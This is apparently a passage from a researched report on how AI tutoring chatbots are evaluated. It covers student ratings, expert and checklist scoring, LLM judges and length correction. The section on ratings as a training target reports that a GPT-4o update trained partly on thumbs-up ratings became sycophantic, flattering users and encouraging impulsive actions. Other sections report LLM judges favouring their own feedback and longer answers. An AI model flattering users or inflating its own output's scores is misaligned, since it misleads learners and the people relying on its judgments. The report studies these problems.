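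Bastani et al. (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested how chatbots affect learning among high school mathematics students. As Asher and colleagues summarize the experiment, students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Students with a GPT-4 tutor restricted to giving hints learned about as much as the textbook group. Asher and colleagues attribute such losses to students asking for answers instead of working through the problems. A student who gets her homework done this way has good reason to call the chatbot helpful. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, users of an ordinary chatbot also learned the least, though they felt they understood the material well.

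### Ratings that come before the test

Students usually rate teaching before they have to use what they learned. The physics students, the medical students and the fence-problem learners all gave their ratings just before the test, and universities typically collect course evaluations before final grades. Chatbots collect ratings even earlier, through a button under the answer.

Success right after getting help is not a much better guide to learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils who practised mathematics with or without AI support. After a mistake, pupils with AI support were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, the clearest gains were only marginally significant and came where the program also required pupils to master each skill before moving on. A pupil who rated the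 support during practice would have seen only the immediate benefit.

Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving an exam early in the course, so that students can compare how much they think they have learned with how much they actually have. They also tried explaining the problem to students. At the start of another physics course taught with active learning, the instructor spent 20 minutes on the evidence that smooth teaching can mislead students about their learning. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. This course had no comparison group without the talk, so some students might have changed their minds anyway.

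Students would have better evidence if they gave their ratings after a test, but the ratings might then mostly reflect their scores. Satisfaction similarly tended to rise with marks in the Ljubljana bioinformatics course.

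## Expert scoring, automated scoring and corrections for style

As alternatives to uncorrected student ratings, universities and developers can have subject experts score a chatbot's answers, use software to compare the answers with an answer key, or statistically adjust student ratings for answer length and style. These methods also produce errors, so they need to be tested the same way as student ratings, by how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

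### What experts notice and miss

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 249 exchanges between students and CodeHelp, a programming tutor built on a language model. The students were working on a C++ assignment in spring 2024. Each expert independently judged whether the tutor's reply met five criteria.

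| Criterion | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a mistake in the student's work | 53% | 51% |
| Located the mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Gave guidance relevant to it | 41% | 39% |
| The guidance was accurate | 89% | 88% |
| The suggested next steps were correct | 83% | 87% |

The experts found most of the guidance accurate, but only about half of the replies fully recognised the student's mistake. A reply might, for example, correctly explain how a program releases memory when the student's mistake was in the code that copies it. Such a reply contains nothing false, so it would rate highly on factual correctness alone. The student may also miss the problem, because she couldn't find the mistake herself.

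The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounts for how strict each expert was and how hard each criterion was to meet. The experts were almost equally strict, but they may still have disagreed about particular replies, since two equally strict experts could each approve a different half of them. The researchers concluded from the model that recognising and locating mistakes were the hardest criteria for the tutor to meet, but the experts' own scores were lowest for relevant guidance. Both experts scored every reply on every criterion, so the model should have ranked the criteria in the same order as those scores, and the scores in the table are the safer guide.

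These experts tended to rate longer replies slightly lower. Length had a correlation of about −.2 with a reply's estimated quality and −.3 with its score for guidance. The experts did not necessarily mark replies down for being long, because harder problems may have led to both longer and worse replies.

In another study, longer feedback scored somewhat higher. For *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected feedback from nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 on 90 beginners' descriptions of short Python programs. Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages without knowing who had written them. A message could earn two points on each of five criteria, which included acknowledging what the student had got right and not giving away the answer. The model averaged 8.5 out of 10, and the teaching assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6.

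Across the ten authors, average score and average length correlated at .50, but with so few authors this could be chance (p = .14). Without the highest-scoring assistant, the correlation falls to about .35. That assistant was a co-instructor with a strong interest in teaching, who might have scored well with shorter messages too. The assistant who wrote the most scored slightly below average, mainly for revealing too much of the answer. The rubric may also favour length, since praising one part of an answer, pointing out a mistake in another and suggesting a next step takes more words than doing only one of these.

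Even after three rounds of practice together, the three raters agreed only moderately. Their total scores had a kappa of 0.55 to 0.58. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

Agreement was much lower when Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a blind comparison of human and AI tutors in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*. They recruited 35 people online who said they had teaching experience, and showed them 210 pairs of dialogues about mathematics word problems. In each pair, one tutor was human and the other was a system built on GPT-4, and a language model played the student in both. Five people judged each pair for engagement, empathy, scaffolding (guiding the student without giving the answer) and conciseness.

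The judges preferred the AI tutor on all four qualities, and its lead was significant on all but engagement. The lead was largest for empathy, where the AI tutor would have won about 57% of the votes if nobody had chosen a tie. Kappa was between 0.11 and 0.25, so the judges often disagreed about which tutor was better in a given pair.

These judges seem to have had some of the same difficulties as students. Each judge's verdicts on different qualities agreed more closely than different judges' verdicts on the same quality. This suggests that a general impression influenced all four verdicts, much as the Göttingen students' marks for language and accuracy overlapped. The judges also found the AI tutor more concise, although its full dialogues were longer in 135 of the 210 pairs. But they saw only the first five turns, so they could not have known the full length. The researchers suspect that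 typing mistakes made the human tutors seem less engaging.

The comparison can't show whether teachers notice errors, because the researchers chose a tutor with rules that prevent incorrect feedback. They had found problems in 6 of 30 dialogues with GPT-4o alone, including one wrong answer. In a smaller comparison using GPT-4o, the judges' preferences were much the same.

Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* that learners, and often teachers, have difficulty detecting some failures in feedback. The paper describes part of L2-Bench, a benchmark for AI in language teaching, which assesses feedback on six qualities, including whether it identifies the right problem, explains the likely cause and concentrates on what matters most to the learner. A student who writes the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, or may have misunderstood when to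 use the past tense. Feedback that explains the wrong cause can be true and clear but still not help the student. The claim about teachers is plausible, because a teacher who sees one sentence can't be sure why the student wrote it, but the researchers did not measure how many failures teachers miss.

Experts can also be distracted by an answer's length and grammar. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compared how crowd workers, experts and language models judged deliberately flawed answers. Overall, they rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Experts' main advantage over students is their subject knowledge, which they have to use to check each claim.

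### Answer keys and checklists

For questions with one right answer, an answer key is the simplest automated method. A developer can put 500 exam questions to a chatbot and have a program count the answers that match the key. A friendly tone can't affect the count. But a key usually covers only the final answer. On the cylinder question in Göttingen, the ChatGPT answer that named the solid cylinder for the wrong reason would have matched the key.

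Researchers can score explanations and hints with a checklist written for each question. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,490 tutoring situations in six science and mathematics subjects. Experts wrote about ten criteria for each situation and gave each criterion a weight of 5, 1 or −5. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

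In one situation, a student needs a hint for calculating a standard deviation. A reply earns 5 points for explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units, and 1 point for clear formatting. It loses 5 points for revealing the final answer. If these were the only criteria:

- A well-formatted reply that explains the square root would score (5 + 1) / 6 = 100%.
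- The same reply in plain text would score 5 / 6 = 83%.
- A well-formatted reply that also reveals the answer would score (5 + 1 − 5) / 6 = 17%.

The second reply loses a sixth of the marks for layout alone. The criteria can therefore make an automated score favor a certain style, even if the scoring is perfectly consistent.

A checklist can also favour long replies, because each additional point covered can earn marks. Srinivasa and colleagues tested OpenAI's study mode, a version of GPT-5 that teaches through dialogue. It scored 47%, compared with 55% for GPT-5 itself. Study mode often explained one step and then asked the student a question, and even its complete replies were more concise and met fewer criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't suit partial replies, and they left study mode out of the main ranking. A short question can teach better, as it did for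 the practised skills in the experiment by Asher and colleagues.

No model scored above 56%, but the researchers had kept only situations in which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. The scores therefore compare models on difficult cases and don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. Companies have since released much stronger models.

Benchmarks also tend to be designed as if students will cooperate. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, used a language model to analyse 9,490 chats from benchmarks and real deployments. Students in real deployments were less likely to take up a tutor's hints and questions than those in the benchmark dialogues, and often steered the conversation towards their own goals, which isn't necessarily bad for them. A tutor can therefore score well on a benchmark for hints that many students would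 ignore.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

*TutorBench* used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, to decide whether a reply met each criterion. The paper tested this judge, Claude Sonnet 4, against verdicts from three experts on each of 2,475 criteria. The judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 75% of the time, so on these criteria the judge was about as reliable as another expert. The percentages look high partly because there were only two options, pass and fail. If half of the verdicts were passes, two judges who guessed would agree 50% of the time, and 78% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.56.

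*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* used an LLM judge to give answers up to five points for covering the same teaching points as reference answers written by one expert. The researchers checked the judge on 100 answers that an expert had also scored. Half were padded with filler and half were concise but incomplete, so the check could show whether the judge gave points for length rather than completeness. Its score matched the expert's exactly for 55% of the answers and was within one point for 92%. The researchers also used these answers to refine the judge's instructions, so agreement on new answers may be lower.

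This judge produced the scores behind the finding that Gemini 3 Flash outperformed typical educators, with an average of 3.3 against 2.9. Random scoring errors would largely cancel out over 170 questions, but a consistent preference for a chatbot's writing style would not. All 100 answers in the check came from language models, so it could not show whether the judge scored people's answers fairly. Educators who were short of time may also have scored lower because they gave one useful pointer and left out other teaching points in the reference answer.

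When o1 scored the same messages as Chen and colleagues' human raters, it favoured its own feedback, scoring it higher than the humans did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. Using a different model as the judge may not solve this, because earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that language models favour text that is predictable to them, including text by similar models.

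| What the judges scored | Agreement between experts | Agreement between LLM judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on descriptions of code (Chen and colleagues) | kappa 0.55–0.58 | kappa 0.31–0.41 |
| Pass or fail on specific criteria (Srinivasa and colleagues) | 75% | 78% |
| Answers to programming questions (*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*) | one expert only | kappa 0.66 |

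The tasks and versions of kappa differ, so the table is not a ranking of the judges. Specific criteria probably help, though, because judges can more easily decide whether a reply mentions the square root of the variance than whether its guidance is likely to improve a student's understanding.

The order of the answers can also affect an LLM judge's verdict. When Pal Chowdhury and colleagues had three language models compare the tutoring dialogues, the verdicts sometimes changed after the researchers swapped the order of the two dialogues. They counted these cases as ties.

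LLM judges are also known to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction that predicts which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. With the correction, the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But people's preferences also depend on length, so agreement with them is not evidence that a judge recognises errors.

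A developer could test the judge better by giving it correct answers and versions with planted errors, matched in length and style, then calculating its AUC as researchers do for students. Current models would probably do better than the judges from 2024 and 2025, but a developer still needs to test them on the course's own material because its terms and methods may differ from those in the models' training data.

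### Correcting paired choices for length

Where users choose between two answers, a statistical correction can estimate which system they would prefer if the answers were equally long. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), added such a correction to the Bradley-Terry model. They call it style control, although length was by far the most important feature they corrected for. With length as the only feature, the formula is

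P(A preferred to B) = σ(*a* − *b* + *γd*)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two systems on a logarithmic scale, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The length difference *d* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-word difference counts for much more when the shorter answer has 20 words (*d* = 0.33) than when it has 500 (*d* = 0.02). The effect of length, *γ*, is positive if people tend to choose longer answers.

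Suppose students compare chatbots A and B 1,000 times:

- In 800 pairs, A's answer is three times as long as B's, so *d* = 0.5. Students prefer A in 460 of these pairs, or 57.5%.
- In the other 200 pairs, the answers are equally long, so *d* = 0. Students prefer A in 90 of them, or 45%.

A wins 550 of the 1,000 comparisons, so it would come first in an uncorrected ranking. In the pairs of equal length, σ(*a* − *b*) = 0.45, so *a* − *b* is about −0.2. In the other pairs, σ(−0.2 + 0.5*γ*) = 0.575, so −0.2 + 0.5*γ* is about 0.3 and *γ* is about 1. After the correction, B comes first, because students would prefer A only 45% of the time if the answers were equally long.

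The calculation works only if *d* varies from pair to pair. If A's answers were always three times as long as B's, nobody could tell whether students chose them for their length or for something else.

The correction can't account for errors that students didn't notice. Suppose A is wrong in 2% of its answers and B in 10%, and students notice none of the errors. Their 1,000 choices and the answer lengths would be the same as before, so the calculation would still put B first, although B is wrong five times as often.

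Correcting for length can also remove real value. A's longer answers might contain worked examples that help students understand. The *γ* of 1 would then measure the value of the examples rather than a bias towards length, and A would deserve its first place. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, and say they want to run randomised trials. In a course, researchers could add either an example or an equal amount of padding to the same answer. If students preferred only the version with the example, length alone would not explain their choice.

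A single *γ* also describes only the average student. If beginners prefer long answers and advanced students prefer short ones, the two effects may cancel out and leave *γ* near zero. The correction would then change almost nothing, even though length influenced both groups.

When the researchers applied their correction in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking that corrects for answers' length, formatting and loading time.

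### When ratings become a training target

Ratings have a greater effect when a company uses them to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a question, each reply gets a reward score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If some of the scores come from users, the model learns to write what users rate highly, whatever their reasons.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they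 sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the release the wrong decision.

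The account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The company still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it used thumbs-up ratings in both the training and the trial with users. If users reward flattery, the same kind of rating is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to flatter them. A developer therefore needs at least one test that does not depend on the ratings used in training.

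A bias that hardly affects average ratings can still change a model through training. Suppose students rate replies that accept their mistaken ideas 4.1 out of 5 on average, and replies that correct them 3.9. Nobody would notice the difference in a course survey, but training that compares the two kinds of reply thousands of times would push the model towards agreeing with students' mistakes.

Researchers have also trained chatbot tutors on preferences, but no published study appears to have trained one on student ratings and then checked whether it became less accurate. The closest work is by Scarlatos et al. (2025), who, according to Chen and colleagues, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of tutoring replies to favour the better reply in each pair. They chose the better reply using GPT-4o's scores for teaching quality and another model's prediction of whether the student's next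 answer would be correct.

The trained tutor did better than GPT-4o on the predicted answers and about as well on the scores for teaching quality. The tutor had been trained to do well on both measures, so these results alone don't show that students would learn more. Two people who compared replies in 50 cases also preferred the trained tutor, but their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 is no agreement).

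Training on human judgments doesn't always make a model flatter its users. Neagu and colleagues cite Google's LearnLM as a tutor trained with human feedback, and pupils in the British trial did well with it. However, human tutors supervised it and the trial did not isolate the effect of this training, so the result shows only that such training is compatible with good teaching. The effect of the training depends largely on who gives the feedback and whether they check the content.

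### Who should judge what

Students, experts and tests can each answer questions that the others can't, so a university can divide the work between them.

| Question | Main source of evidence | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Experts, answer keys and tests of code | Students' reports of suspected errors |
| Is it clear? | Students at the intended level | A short question that requires the explanation |
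| Is it useful for the task? | Students using it for real work | Logs of what they do next |
| Does it help them learn? | A later test without the chatbot | A comparison group with other help |

Experts are the best judges of correctness, provided they have time to check. They should solve any problem that has a definite solution before reading the chatbot's answer, so that a smooth explanation doesn't make them miss a mistake. A second expert should score at least some of the same answers, because a single expert's error would otherwise look like an error by the chatbot.

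An LLM judge can help experts decide which answers to read. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a term and 300 of them are wrong. A judge flags 240 of the wrong answers and 485 of the correct ones. Experts who read the 725 flagged answers would find an error in one of every three, compared with one in 33 if they chose answers at random. But 60 wrong answers would remain among the 9,275 the judge did not flag. Experts should read a random sample of those too, or the reported error rate will leave out every error the judge misses.

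Experts are less suited to judging clarity, because they already understand the subject and may not notice a missing step. In the study by Phung and colleagues, teachers approved of some hints that students found unhelpful. Students can say where they got lost, and a short question afterwards can show whether they understood an explanation that seemed clear.

Students can judge how useful an answer was only for the task they had in mind, which may be finishing an assignment when their teacher wanted them to practise. The university can also check the logs to see whether a student's next attempt worked, but to find out whether she can do the task alone, it needs to test her without the chatbot, preferably some days later and with new problems.

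A university comparing several chatbots can set a maximum error rate, have experts check which systems meet it, and let students choose among those that do. It should not average its evaluation results into one score, because a pleasant tone could then make up for wrong answers. If two systems remain close, testing how much students learn from each is a better way to decide than collecting more ratings.
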